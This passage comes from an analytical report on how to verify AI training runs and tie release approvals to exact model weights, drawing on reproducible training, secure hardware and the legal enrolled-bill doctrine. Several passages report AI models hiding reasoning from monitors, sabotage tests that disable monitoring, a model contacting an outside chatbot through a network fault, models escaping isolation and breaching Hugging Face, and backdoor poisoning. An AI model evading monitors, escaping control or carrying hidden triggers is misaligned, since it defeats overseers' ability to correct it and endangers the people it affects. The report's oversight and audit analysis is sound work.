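Donaghy and colleagues, from the company Gensyn, removed the need to allow for rounding. They trained Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, using software that performs every calculation in a fixed order on any supported chip. They published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundred steps. The original run used 48 GPUs, but anyone can repeat one of its steps on a single ordinary computer and should get exactly the same bits. Repeating all 80,957 steps on one machine is not feasible, so Gensyn wants many people to check a few steps each.

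An exact comparison leaves little to argue about, and it has no tolerance within which a small change could go undetected. Suppose an engineer had added 250 undisclosed documents to this run, each in a different step. Rerunning about 960 randomly chosen steps, or 1.2 per cent of the total, would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If all the documents had gone into a single step, the chance would be only 1.2 per cent, though a model might not retain what it learned from one step.

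This method made training about five times slower than with standard software optimised for the same GPUs. Partly for this reason, Gensyn trained Open-1B on a tenth as much text as the comparable model OLMo 2 1B. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks where OLMo scored 31.9. The calculations also depend on a proprietary Gensyn library. Unless somebody writes an independent version, an auditor who uses that library to check Gensyn's work has the problem that Thompson described.

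A developer faces less overhead if it only needs to repeat its own run on its own machines. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model, is deterministic from end to end. It also cites work on running models, where fixing the order of calculation slowed matrix multiplication, the main operation, by about 20 per cent. An outside auditor would then need the same type of hardware or a program that imitates it. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes a program that, according to Xia and colleagues, exactly reproduces an NVIDIA GPU's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor.

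### Training inside protected hardware

The attestation described earlier for running models could also cover training. If the attested program hashed its training data and final weights, the chip's signed statement would link the data, the code and the model without anyone having to repeat the training.

Training inside protected areas was difficult when only ordinary processors had them. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) calls full training there "often impractical" and suggests a compromise for older equipment. A small protected program keeps the model's state and the random numbers, an unprotected GPU does the heavy calculations, and the protected program rechecks a random sample of those calculations. The sampled reruns in *Trusting What You Cannot See* can work with fewer saved checkpoints if the client recomputes the missing ones.

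Newer GPUs have protected modes of their own. *PAL\*M* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's H100 makes it possible to train inside a protected area. The slowdown may be small, since *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites less than 7 per cent for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. However, those figures are for running models, and training involves much more traffic between GPUs.

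As with running models, the customer has to trust the chip's maker and whoever has physical access to the machine. A company that trains models in its own data centre would have physical access to the hardware used to verify its training. The chip's signed measurement covers only the software loaded at launch, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), so the training data would need its own hashes.

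### False records, trade secrets and delay

Sealing a record prevents anyone from changing it later, but the developer might have falsified it before sealing it. Random reruns can expose false entries but are less useful against an incomplete record. A developer could keep a perfect record of one run, then fine-tune the model for another day and release the result. The audit covers the deployed model only if the last checkpoint in the record has the same hash as the weights in the signed manifest, so even an audit of the whole history needs this identity check.

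Developers also have good reason not to hand over the record. The verifier in Choi and colleagues' scheme sees the training data, weights and code, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. They suggest running the check on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, so that the developer discloses only hashes outside the cluster. Cryptographic proofs of training could reveal even less. Xia and colleagues mention two systems, VeriLoRA and VFT, that prove facts about fine-tuning without disclosing private data, but generating the proofs takes extra computation.

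An audit does not have to delay a release. Jia and colleagues allowed for "lazy verification", in which the developer publishes hashes of the data immediately and reveals the data only if somebody asks for a check. A regulator could require every developer to seal its records before release and examine them only after an incident. This would take little work, and the threat of an audit might deter cheating. But by the time auditors found a problem, people might have been using the model for months.

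### When inspection cannot verify the product

Medical device makers have long sold products that they cannot fully inspect. Testing whether a sealed syringe is sterile means opening it, so a factory can't test every syringe it sells. Instead, it validates the process. Before production begins, the factory shows that its steriliser reliably kills even resistant microbes at a set temperature and time. It then monitors each batch to confirm that the conditions were the same.

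American regulations used to state directly that a manufacturer had to validate a process if later inspection and testing could not fully verify its results. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) replaced that text in its *Medical devices quality system regulation amendments* (2024), mainly by adopting the 2016 edition of the international standard ISO 13485. The change took effect on February 2, 2026, according to FDA's *Quality and Compliance (Medical Devices)*. The current section 820.10, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Requirements for a quality management system*, requires manufacturers to comply with the standard. Clause 7.5.6 of ISO 13485 now contains the duty to validate, and it also covers output that a manufacturer could check afterwards but doesn't.

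The reason for this rule seems to apply to AI models, since tests of a finished model can miss a backdoor or a trait that appears only under one prompt. But validation works for syringes because engineers know which temperatures kill which microbes and the factory repeats the same process millions of times. Nobody knows which data and settings guarantee a safe model, and developers usually change their methods for each new model.

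An auditor who reran every step of a training run would therefore know that the developer had followed its recipe, but not whether the recipe was good. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that their audit does not remove a model's biases. Xia and colleagues exclude from their scope harmful data that the provider has openly committed to using, because a rerun with the same data gives the same result. The penalty that Google accidentally applied to a model's reasoning would have passed such an audit too, because it was part of the actual training. Somebody would have had to read the training configuration and recognise the mistake.

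## Do developers and regulators tie approval to one exact model?

AI companies publish long accounts of how they decide to release a model, but they usually identify the model by a product name, such as GPT-6 Astra. A name can cover several sets of weights, and several products can share the same weights. Governments mostly use the same names, although one European form has a space for a hash. Factories that sterilise syringes, by contrast, keep records linking each batch to the conditions inside the steriliser, so an inspector can trace a syringe to its sterilisation cycle.

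### Who approves a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's current procedure, set out in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, reports that each review covers the safeguards as well as the model. Before employees can use a model outside its isolated environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as its developers intend and how easily monitors can follow what it is doing. Some of these tests replay records of past work in Codex, the company's programming tool. Before public release, OpenAI runs further tests, attacks the model with automated tools and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers.

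OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. Under the framework, OpenAI records why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable, taking account of recommendations from its Safety Advisory Group. It also records the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might stop holding. This written justification is the closest thing in the framework to a signed approval. But the framework does not mention checkpoints or hashes, or explain how a justification identifies the model it covers. OpenAI may keep that information in its internal records.

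OpenAI had mixed safety evidence when it decided to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, it found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports a test in which both models were asked to change how they wrote their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words. In reasoning of between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time and Sol 16.1 per cent. A model with that much control over its written reasoning could more easily hide its plans from a monitor. OpenAI released Astra anyway because it judged that the model was more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions, though someone else could have weighed the same evidence differently.

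Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. Judging by its number, GPT-6.1 looks like a modest update to GPT-6, which OpenAI had just approved. If the approval of GPT-6 had automatically covered updates, OpenAI could have released GPT-6.1 under that approval.

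One test in the system card suggests that OpenAI's engineers think of approval as applying to individual checkpoints. OpenAI gave Astra a programming job in a copy of some of its own systems and told it to commit sabotage at the same time without being noticed. The possible acts included disabling monitoring and deploying "an unapproved checkpoint". The description of the test does not explain how a checkpoint becomes approved. A specialised monitor that could see everything Astra did caught nearly all of the sabotage, but the monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice sometimes gave the sabotage too low a priority to alert the security team. A signature check could block an unapproved checkpoint even if every monitor missed it.

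OpenAI can also withdraw permission from a running model. 日本時事新聞 describes Control Room, a central system for the company's research work. After an order to stop, a model's output ends within 35 seconds. The computers briefly store the last permission they received, which causes the delay, and OpenAI is trying to remove the delay. If Control Room fails, output from OpenAI's frontier models stops too. The design resembles the expiring timestamps in The Update Framework, but with a much shorter interval. Someone still has to give the order, and on September 20, 2026, OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop a training job in which a model had used a fault in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors had noticed within 15 minutes, and a person began looking into it three minutes later.

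Some dangers arise before a release needs approval. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were running with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could measure their full abilities, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI did not plan to release the research model mainly responsible, so a release board would never have considered it. OpenAI's September guidelines on safety cases, which apply during training, include rules for investigating such incidents.

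### When Anthropic and Google test again

Other developers have comparable policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists accountability and the timing of tests among the subjects these policies share. Companies may commit to testing before deployment, during training or after release, and the details vary.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has the final say on how a model affects the company's risk assessment. The October 2024 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy required another full assessment of a model after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the training methods, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 allowed the general release of a model that had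 reached certain dangerous levels of capability only after the "appropriate corporate governance body" had found its safety case adequate. Both companies have since revised these policies.

Under a rule like Anthropic's, the engineer in the invented case could have moved from checkpoint 41,000 to 41,500 without triggering a full assessment. This is reasonable for testing, because a full assessment takes weeks and a training run produces far too many checkpoints to assess them all. But a rule about when to test again does not have to determine what an approval covers. A company could rely on its old test results and still require somebody to sign each new file before deployment. Neither rule settles whether the person who approves a release also records the exact file.

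### When the tested model is not the released one

In April 2025, Meta announced that its new open model, Llama 4 Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. The score, which put Meta in second place, came from a version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. Meta's announcement called it an "experimental chat version", but LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer. When LMArena tested the released version, it came 32nd.

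Meta's disclosure was accurate but easy to overlook, so readers assumed that the score announced with Maverick belonged to the model they could download. Publishing the hash of the model LMArena tested would have prevented this confusion, because anyone who downloaded Maverick could have seen that the files did not match.

The Financial Times raised a similar concern about safety tests in the same month, reporting that OpenAI commonly tested earlier checkpoints instead of the models it released. A former member of the company's technical staff called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were basically identical to the final models. Both could have been right, because even if the checkpoints behaved almost identically, the public would still have to take the company's word for it.

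OpenAI has sometimes explained how the model it tested differs from the one it released. The "Scope of testing" section of the system card for its reasoning model o1 lists the two checkpoints behind the results as "o1-near-final-checkpoint" and "o1-dec5-release". Between the first checkpoint and the later releases, OpenAI improved how well the model followed instructions and kept to a requested format, without changing the underlying base model. It decided that the earlier safety results still applied, but warned that the model in use might perform slightly differently because of its final parameters, system prompt and other updates.

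This is more useful than a product name alone, because readers know which versions OpenAI tested, what changed and what it concluded. They can disagree with the conclusion, for instance because a model that follows instructions better may also follow harmful ones better. But they have to rely on OpenAI's label, because they cannot check that the model answering their questions is the December 5 release.

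Testers sometimes use a version that nobody will release. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may score badly on a biology test because it declines to answer, so OpenAI also makes a "helpful-only" version that is much less likely to refuse. For some tests of whether a model has reached the most dangerous level of biological ability, the Astra card gives one score for Astra and one for a new helpful-only model. The last column shows OpenAI's provisional threshold for concern.

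| What the model had to predict | Astra | Helpful-only version | Level of concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| How mutations change a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Which animals' cells certain bat viruses can enter | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations appear in evolving bacterial viruses and plasmids (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The two versions' scores differed slightly, and neither version was consistently higher. All the scores were well below the level of concern, so the choice of version would not have affected the decision. It could easily matter for a model that scored near that level.

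Outside evaluators also tested a mixture of versions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a pre-release checkpoint of Astra, a helpful-only checkpoint and two configurations with safeguards. The pre-release checkpoint scored 57.8 per cent on a virology test, the highest score SecureBio had recorded. On a task of rebuilding biological AI models from published papers, the helpful-only checkpoint reached 83 per cent of the published performance, compared with 69 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI disclosed which kind of checkpoint produced each result. A release authority would also need to know how the pre-release checkpoint differed from the final one.

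OpenAI warns that the scores for older models in Astra's card may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch, so the GPT-5.6 Sol in these comparisons may not be exactly the model first released to the public. On September 22, OpenAI corrected the card's scores for Astra on a set of health questions because it had configured the test wrongly. A week later it added an appendix on Dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. Anyone checking what OpenAI knew when it approved Astra would therefore need the first version of the card as well as the right version of the weights.

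OpenAI has since begun to give some outsiders closer access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) introduces a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The pilot includes a secure environment on OpenAI's premises and rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. If OpenAI allowed it, an assessor working there could record the hash of each model tested and compare it with the released model's hash.

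### A space for a hash in Europe

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. Their providers must document how they trained and tested each model. Providers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties mostly concern process. European officials do not approve these models before release, so there is no official signature to compare with the presiding officers' signatures.

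A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it. Its documentation form has an entry for the model's authenticity, where a provider can give "a secure hash if binaries are distributed", or the service's web address if the provider keeps the model on its own servers. The entry applies only where such evidence is available.

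A company that publishes its weights, as Meta did with Llama, can tell regulators exactly which files it means. For a closed model such as Claude, a web address identifies only where customers reach the model. The company could change the weights behind that address, and the address it gave regulators would still be correct.

European law defines a model very broadly. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a model begins with its large pretraining run, and anything the same company does to it afterwards is part of the same model. Checkpoints 41,000 and 41,500 would therefore be one model, as would two versions separated by months of post-training.

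The guidelines use computing power as an indicator of whether a different company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one. The limit is a third of the computing power used in the original training, or 10²⁵ operations for a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ to train. Very few modifications would come near it, although much smaller ones, such as Souly and colleagues' poisoned fine-tuning, can change a model's behaviour in important ways. The limit sensibly spares small companies from documenting a whole model they did not build, but it is a poor guide to whether an old safety assessment still applies.

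The code deals with that problem separately, by having companies send the EU's AI Office a report on each powerful model's risks. OpenAI commits to updating its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. Further post-training that materially changes the model's abilities, a riskier use of the model, or a serious incident could do this. For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether an update is due. It does not consider one necessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code.

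This rule depends on whether a change matters, which a hash cannot show. The company has to judge that, and it also has to notice that something has changed. Anthropic's evaluations failed to detect a change in August 2025.

The EU AI Act comes closer to an enrolled bill in its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider must sign a declaration that the system complies with the law. Under Annex V, the declaration must give the system's name and type and any other "unambiguous reference" that allows people to identify and trace it. The provider therefore signs for an identified system and also vouches for the process behind it. A hash would be a natural reference, although the Act does not require one. If somebody later changes the system substantially, it needs a new conformity assessment.

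### California and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest of these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer must publish a report on each new frontier model, or "substantially modified" version of an existing one, no later than its release. The law does not define how much modification is substantial, but it requires each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides.

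OpenAI's framework provides for lighter tests when the company releases an updated model or has reason to think that a model's risks have changed. Those tests help it decide whether it needs more safeguards or a new report. The framework sets no numerical limit on how much a model can change before either is needed. An outsider who thought that OpenAI had skipped a required report would have to argue that the change was material, probably without access to either version of the model.

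Illinois's SB 315 would require developers to publish a report before deploying a new or substantially modified model, and would add yearly outside audits. When the law firm Akerman analysed the bill in 2026, it had passed both chambers but the governor had not signed it. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, perhaps a dozen companies. From 2028, an independent auditor with access to unredacted documents would examine each company's compliance every year. The lead auditor would sign a certification, and the company would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

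That signature would cover a company's conduct over a year, not a particular model. It resembles the certificate of correct procedure that Illinois's presiding officers sign for each bill. But those officers vouch for their own legislature, whereas SB 315 would bar an AI company from choosing an auditor with whom it shares a financial interest. The state's Attorney General could also sue a company for breaking its own framework, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

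OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objected that there were no established standards or qualified evaluators and warned of "process for process's sake". TechNet, a group of technology executives, said that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements. This is a serious difficulty for an audit of how well a company manages risk, but comparing the files a company deployed with the ones it had assessed would need no such judgement. In Akerman's account, the weights come up mainly in the rules on security and incidents. For example, a company would have to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes to them, if this led to death or injury.

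### Export controls and a green light

The federal government took a more direct approach in the summer of 2026. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI models. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a policy organisation critical of the administration, quotes the order's assurance that the relevant section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days after the order, the Department of Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Center says this forced Anthropic to remove them from public access. The administration had been concerned about Mythos's hacking abilities since April.

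OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26 as a limited preview. The company said the government had asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners, and that it had told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. In early August, the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for developers of the most capable models but did not publish it.

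The statements that the Center for American Progress quotes identify all of these models by product name, with no version, checkpoint or hash. The government may have used more precise descriptions in private, since OpenAI had shown it the models' capabilities before the launch. The public statements don't show whether the GPT-5.6 released generally in July was the same model that officials had learned about in June, or whether OpenAI would have needed a second go-ahead if it had trained the model further in between.

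A product name was probably the better choice for the restriction on Anthropic. If the Department of Commerce had banned one exact file, Anthropic could have avoided the ban by training the model for one more step, which would have produced a different file. For an approval, naming the exact file is stricter, because any change then needs a new decision. A clearance for "GPT-5.6" without further detail lets the company decide how much it may change.

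Product names also made it unclear what the government was restricting. If Fable and Mythos shared weights in June, as they did in the later 5.1 generation, the order covered both the more restricted product and the less restricted one. Covering both would make sense if officials feared that someone could steal the weights or bypass the safeguards, but it would be harder to justify if they were worried only about what ordinary customers could do with Fable.

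The Center for American Progress argues that these steps amount to licensing, because the government decided who could use a model early and when it could be released to the public. In its view, OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary in name only after what had happened to Anthropic. It also objects that Congress never gave the President this power and that secret standards make it easy to favour friends and punish enemies. The administration was already in court with Anthropic over a separate decision to label the company a supply-chain risk.

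The administration's best defence is that the wording of its order rules out compulsory licensing. It could add that export controls on two models are not a general requirement to seek permission, and OpenAI's launch went ahead within two weeks. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The Center wants Congress to give the President a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with public disclosure and review by the courts.

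OpenAI has not defended the June restrictions in its policy proposals, but it says it will work with Congress on mandatory national safety regulation based on what models can do. It also supports a California bill on standards for AI auditors and wants stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment. Those institutions would have to decide whether a company could keep training a model after they had tested it.

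## Which release rule do the courts' reasons support?

The company frameworks and laws described so far don't say how much weight an approval should carry when somebody later challenges a release. Courts have had to decide this for statutes. They reasoned that people rely on the law, that judges owe the legislature respect, and that the competing records were poor. Courts could also count on the legislature to repeal a bad law. Applied to models, these reasons strongly support treating a signature as decisive about which files an approval covers, but give much weaker support to treating it as proof that the approval was proper.

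### What users rely on

If a court finds that a legislature never validly passed a statute, everything done under that statute comes into question. The government may have to refund taxes, and accepting Gonzalez-Arenas's argument about a missing quorum would have cast doubt on nearly every federal conviction. Withdrawing a model does not undo the work it has already done, such as code it wrote or a contract it translated.

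Withdrawal can still hurt people. A hospital may have spent months testing its software with checkpoint 41,000. Unlike a citizen bound by a law, it could switch to another supplier, but it would have to repeat the tests. The hospital mainly needs the same model every day. It would suffer if the company silently substituted checkpoint 41,500, even if the board had properly approved that one too, so its reliance supports a strict rule on identity.

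It does not support a conclusive rule on validity. The hospital may also have taken the approval as a sign that the company finished its safety tests. If the company had skipped them, a rule against raising that failure would protect the company and harm the hospital.

Even for statutes, a court can examine how a law was made and still protect people who have relied on it. *Separating Law-Making from Sausage-Making* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2011) describes a Canadian case from 1985. The Supreme Court of Canada found that for almost a century Manitoba had broken its constitutional duty to enact its laws in both English and French. Striking down all the invalid laws at once would have left the province without most of its laws, so the court kept them in force temporarily while the legislature translated and re-enacted them.

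### Respect for a release board

In *Marshall Field*, the Supreme Court accepted the officers' signatures partly because Congress is the judges' equal under the Constitution. A release board has no such position. Nobody elects its members, and the company that appoints them earns money from the release.

The difference matters most when the signers know they are certifying something false. Some plaintiffs who challenged the Deficit Reduction Act alleged that the presiding officers and President Bush knew beforehand that the House had voted for a different text. According to Bar-Siman-Tov, a federal appeals court held that the doctrine has no exception even for such a conspiracy. A regulator would have no good reason to give a company the same protection.

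Bar-Siman-Tov doubts that legislatures deserve it either, arguing that the political pressures meant to make lawmakers follow the rules often encourage them to break those rules. The dissertation quotes a California court that objected in 1852 to giving one officer great power with "no guard upon it but his integrity".

A public licensing agency would have a better claim to respect than a company's board. But American courts regularly set aside agency decisions because the agency skipped a required step, so even an agency's approval would not usually be conclusive.

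Inside the company, how far someone checking the signature should defer to it depends on their job. An engineer who loads models onto servers should treat it as final, much as a tax official applies a statute without investigating how it passed. If engineers could reconsider the board's choice, the one who preferred checkpoint 41,500 could deploy it.

A committee that oversees the board must be able to question the board's decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, reports that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can impose conditions on a release or halt it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified during the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had formally requested delays twice and had often asked for more data before its final review. If a signature bound the committee, it would lose this power on the day of release, just as evidence from real use began to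 arrive.

The outside assessors in OpenAI's pilot owe the board no deference either. OpenAI's protocols for them include discussions with employees and cooling-off periods, which would serve little purpose if the assessors had to accept every signature at face value.

### Logs and journals

Chief Justice Beasley distrusted legislative journals because clerks compiled them in a hurry and anyone with access could alter them. Training software can write its log as each step happens, and a company that publishes hashes of the log cannot secretly rewrite it afterwards.

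Comparing separate records can also reveal tampering. Bar-Siman-Tov gives an example from *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*, a 2006 Supreme Court case in which the lawyers disagreed about what an Act on the treatment of detainees meant. The Congressional Record contained statements that appeared to come from the Senate debate, but a television recording showed that somebody had inserted them later. The Court gave them no weight. An auditor can similarly compare a training log with the saved checkpoints.

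However, a log covers only what somebody decided to record. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes a new monitoring system that samples every token and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost. OpenAI now requires the system for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as Sol, but it was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because the company had underestimated that model. The best records may therefore be missing for training runs that prove unexpectedly dangerous.

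Some signatures are also better evidence than others. The enrolment procedure dates from the First Congress, which passed only 118 bills in two years. A joint committee checked each enrolled copy, and the presiding officers signed it in open session. Congress has since abolished the committee. Clerks may have to work as many as 500 amendments into one bill, and since 1981 the Speaker has had standing permission to sign when the House is not sitting. Bar-Siman-Tov concludes that the enrolled bill is now mostly the clerks' assurance that both houses passed it.

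A digital signature is far better evidence than this of which files the signers listed. Minutes, test records and logs, even with gaps, are better evidence than a signature of whether the board met, read the test results and voted.

In *Public Citizen*, the D.C. Circuit said better records were irrelevant because reliance and respect were enough to support the rule. Both reasons are weaker for a company's release, so the quality of the records matters more.

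### Repeal, withdrawal and recall

When Mr Justice Willes told shareholders that they had to obey an Act until Parliament repealed it, he could assume that Parliament was able to repeal it. A company can withdraw a hosted model, which runs only on servers it controls, much faster than a legislature can repeal a law. It can also restore the previous version.

If a model is easy to withdraw, reopening a doubtful approval does less damage, so there is less need for finality. Easy withdrawal could also be an argument for finality, since the company can correct its mistakes without outsiders reopening the approval, but that argument depends on the company's willingness to act. Voters can remove a government that refuses to repeal a bad law, but if only the company can withdraw its model, the people the model harms have to wait for the company to give up revenue.

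Published weights are different because other people have copies. The publisher can sign a new list without the model and ask websites to remove the files, but it cannot delete them from anyone else's computer. A user who wants to keep the model can turn off the signature check.

The California judge quoted in *Marshall Field* preferred an occasional mistaken law to constant uncertainty. That preference is easier to accept when a later law can correct the mistake. Nobody can fully correct a mistaken release of weights, so most of the scrutiny has to come before the signature. Reopening the approval later can do little more than warn users and prevent some new downloads.

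### What finality protects

A company that releases updates every few weeks could spend much of its time defending them if any customer, rival or campaigner could reopen an approval. The harm would be greater if every challenge automatically suspended the release, because someone could then block an update that repaired a security flaw and leave users with the faulty version.

The states' experience suggests that the judges of 1892 overestimated how many challenges there would be. Since 1873, New Jersey has let citizens challenge the way a law was passed. Bar-Siman-Tov counts only 16 reported challenges up to 2005, four of them successful. In the 28 years after Kentucky abandoned the conclusive rule, there was apparently only one challenge, and it failed. But New Jersey allows only a year to bring a challenge and demands strong evidence. AI companies' rivals would also have a commercial reason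 to attack a release, which few people have when a legislature passes a law.

A successful challenge to one law can cast doubt on others. The Kentucky Supreme Court (2018) voided a pension law, SB 151, because of how legislators had passed it, without considering the objections to its content. A trial court had ruled against the law earlier that year. *Is Kentucky's Tax Reform Dead on Arrival*, by the law firm Frost Brown Todd, explains that the trial court's ruling cast doubt on a separate tax reform that had been proceeding smoothly for two months. The reform had introduced a flat 5 per cent income tax and extended sales tax to many services.

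Audits of the process can also become a formality. Bar-Siman-Tov quotes a member of Congress on a budget bill so large that it arrived in a cardboard box. The member had no chance to read it but was allowed to "walk around the box and gaze upon it from several angles". A director who receives a 200-page system card and a huge training log shortly before a vote is in much the same position.

Only the finished model acts on the world. If too few directors attend a board meeting, the model's weights stay the same. How careful a company is does not fully determine whether its model is safe. A reviewer with limited time might therefore learn more by testing the model than by reading the minutes.

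### Faults that stay in the weights

Testing a model is a good substitute for examining the process that produced it only if the tests can find what that process put into the model. Courts can ignore how a statute was passed partly because people can read any effect the process had on the text. In 2004, during an all-night negotiation over a 3,000-page spending bill, congressional staff added a clause that would have given appropriations staff access to individual tax returns. The chairman of the responsible subcommittee said he had not known about it. Once Congress discovered the clause, after passing the bill, anyone could see what it allowed.

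This assumption holds for every statute, so the judges in the enrolled-bill cases did not need to state it, but it often fails for a model. Google's accidental penalty on a model's reasoning and the 250 poisoned documents in the backdoor experiments both left effects in the weights that ordinary tests could miss. A reviewer who refuses to consider such a fault because it concerns procedure may be excluding the best evidence about the model itself.

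The doctrine also does not address whether a law is wise or a model is safe. The D.C. Circuit quotes another appeals court's explanation that the rule covers procedural irregularities before enactment, "not inherent defects in bills as enrolled". A hidden trigger or a dangerous ability is an inherent defect in a model, so even a reviewer who applied the strictest form of the doctrine would have to consider evidence of one.

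### Five cases under four rules

The following invented cases all involve the company whose board approved checkpoint 41,000.

- **Swapped file:** An intruder replaces the weights on the server with a file that does not match the signed manifest.
- **Wrong file signed:** The minutes record a vote for checkpoint 41,000, but an engineer points the signing program at 41,500. The directors sign without comparing the hashes.
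- **Skipped review:** Company rules require an outside biology test before the vote. The company admits that the board voted without it, but says that the board was entitled to waive it.
- **Training accident:** Three months after release, engineers find that a faulty setting had penalised the model for admitting to shortcuts. The board followed every rule and did not know about the setting.
- **Disputed logs:** Company rules require screening of all training data. The log shows that this happened, but a former employee says that one batch went in unscreened. Users have reported strange answers to a rare phrase, which makes them suspect poisoning.

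The table shows whether the approval would survive a challenge under each of the four rules that courts have used for statutes.

| Case | Signature conclusive on everything | Conclusive on disputed facts only | Rebuttable presumption | Full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped file | No approval covers it | No approval covers it | No approval covers it | No approval covers it |
| Wrong file signed | Survives | Survives | Fails | Fails |
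| Skipped review | Survives | Fails if the test was mandatory | Fails if the test was mandatory | Fails if the test was mandatory |
| Training accident | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Disputed logs | Survives | Survives | Survives unless the contrary evidence is clear | Depends on the evidence |

The swapped file is the easiest case because nobody signed it. If the directors sign the wrong file, the problem is the same as with the Deficit Reduction Act, where the difference between 13 and 36 months was worth an estimated $2 billion over five years. Courts still accepted the signed text. The two stricter rules would accept checkpoint 41,500 for the same reason, even though the board had never considered it.

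Kentucky has a more precise remedy. Under *Ky. Rev. Stat. § 446.017* (1980), if the enrolled text differs materially from the bill the legislature passed, only the wording that does not match is void. In *Public Citizen*, a wireless industry group similarly argued that a court could remove the provision on medical equipment without affecting the filing fee. Nobody can cut 500 training steps out of a set of weights in this way. But the company still has checkpoint 41,000, so the directors can sign the file they meant to approve and deploy it instead.

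A conclusive signature can encourage people to break the rules, as the skipped review shows. In a 1951 Washington state case that Bar-Siman-Tov recounts, the lawyers defending a statute did not deny that the legislature had violated the state constitution when it passed the law. The court summed up their position as "So what?", because its earlier decisions left it no way to find out whether the violation had occurred. The strictest rule would let the company give the same answer about the biology test.

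Nobody disputes what happened, so under the Fifth Circuit's approach a reviewer would decide whether the company's rules allowed the board to waive the test. The result would be less certain if the signed manifest stated that every review was complete, because the company's admission would then contradict the manifest, as the officers' sworn statements did in *Harwood*.

None of the four rules handles the training accident. The board followed its procedure, so even a full review of that procedure would uphold the approval of an unsafe model. A legislature can repeal a bad law, and a release rule likewise needs a way to reconsider a model's safety when the board has done nothing wrong.

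For the disputed logs, the outcome depends mostly on which side loses when the evidence is unclear. The two stricter rules would not let the challenger contradict the log. Under Kentucky's presumption, the former employee's word would probably not be enough to rebut the log, but a storage record showing the unscreened batch might be. Whichever rule applies, somebody would still have to test the rare phrase and examine the suspect batch to find out whether the phrase is a trigger.

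### A mixed rule

The cases suggest using different rules for identity, validity and fitness. The rule proposed here is based on the comparison with statutes, and no court, company or regulator has adopted it.

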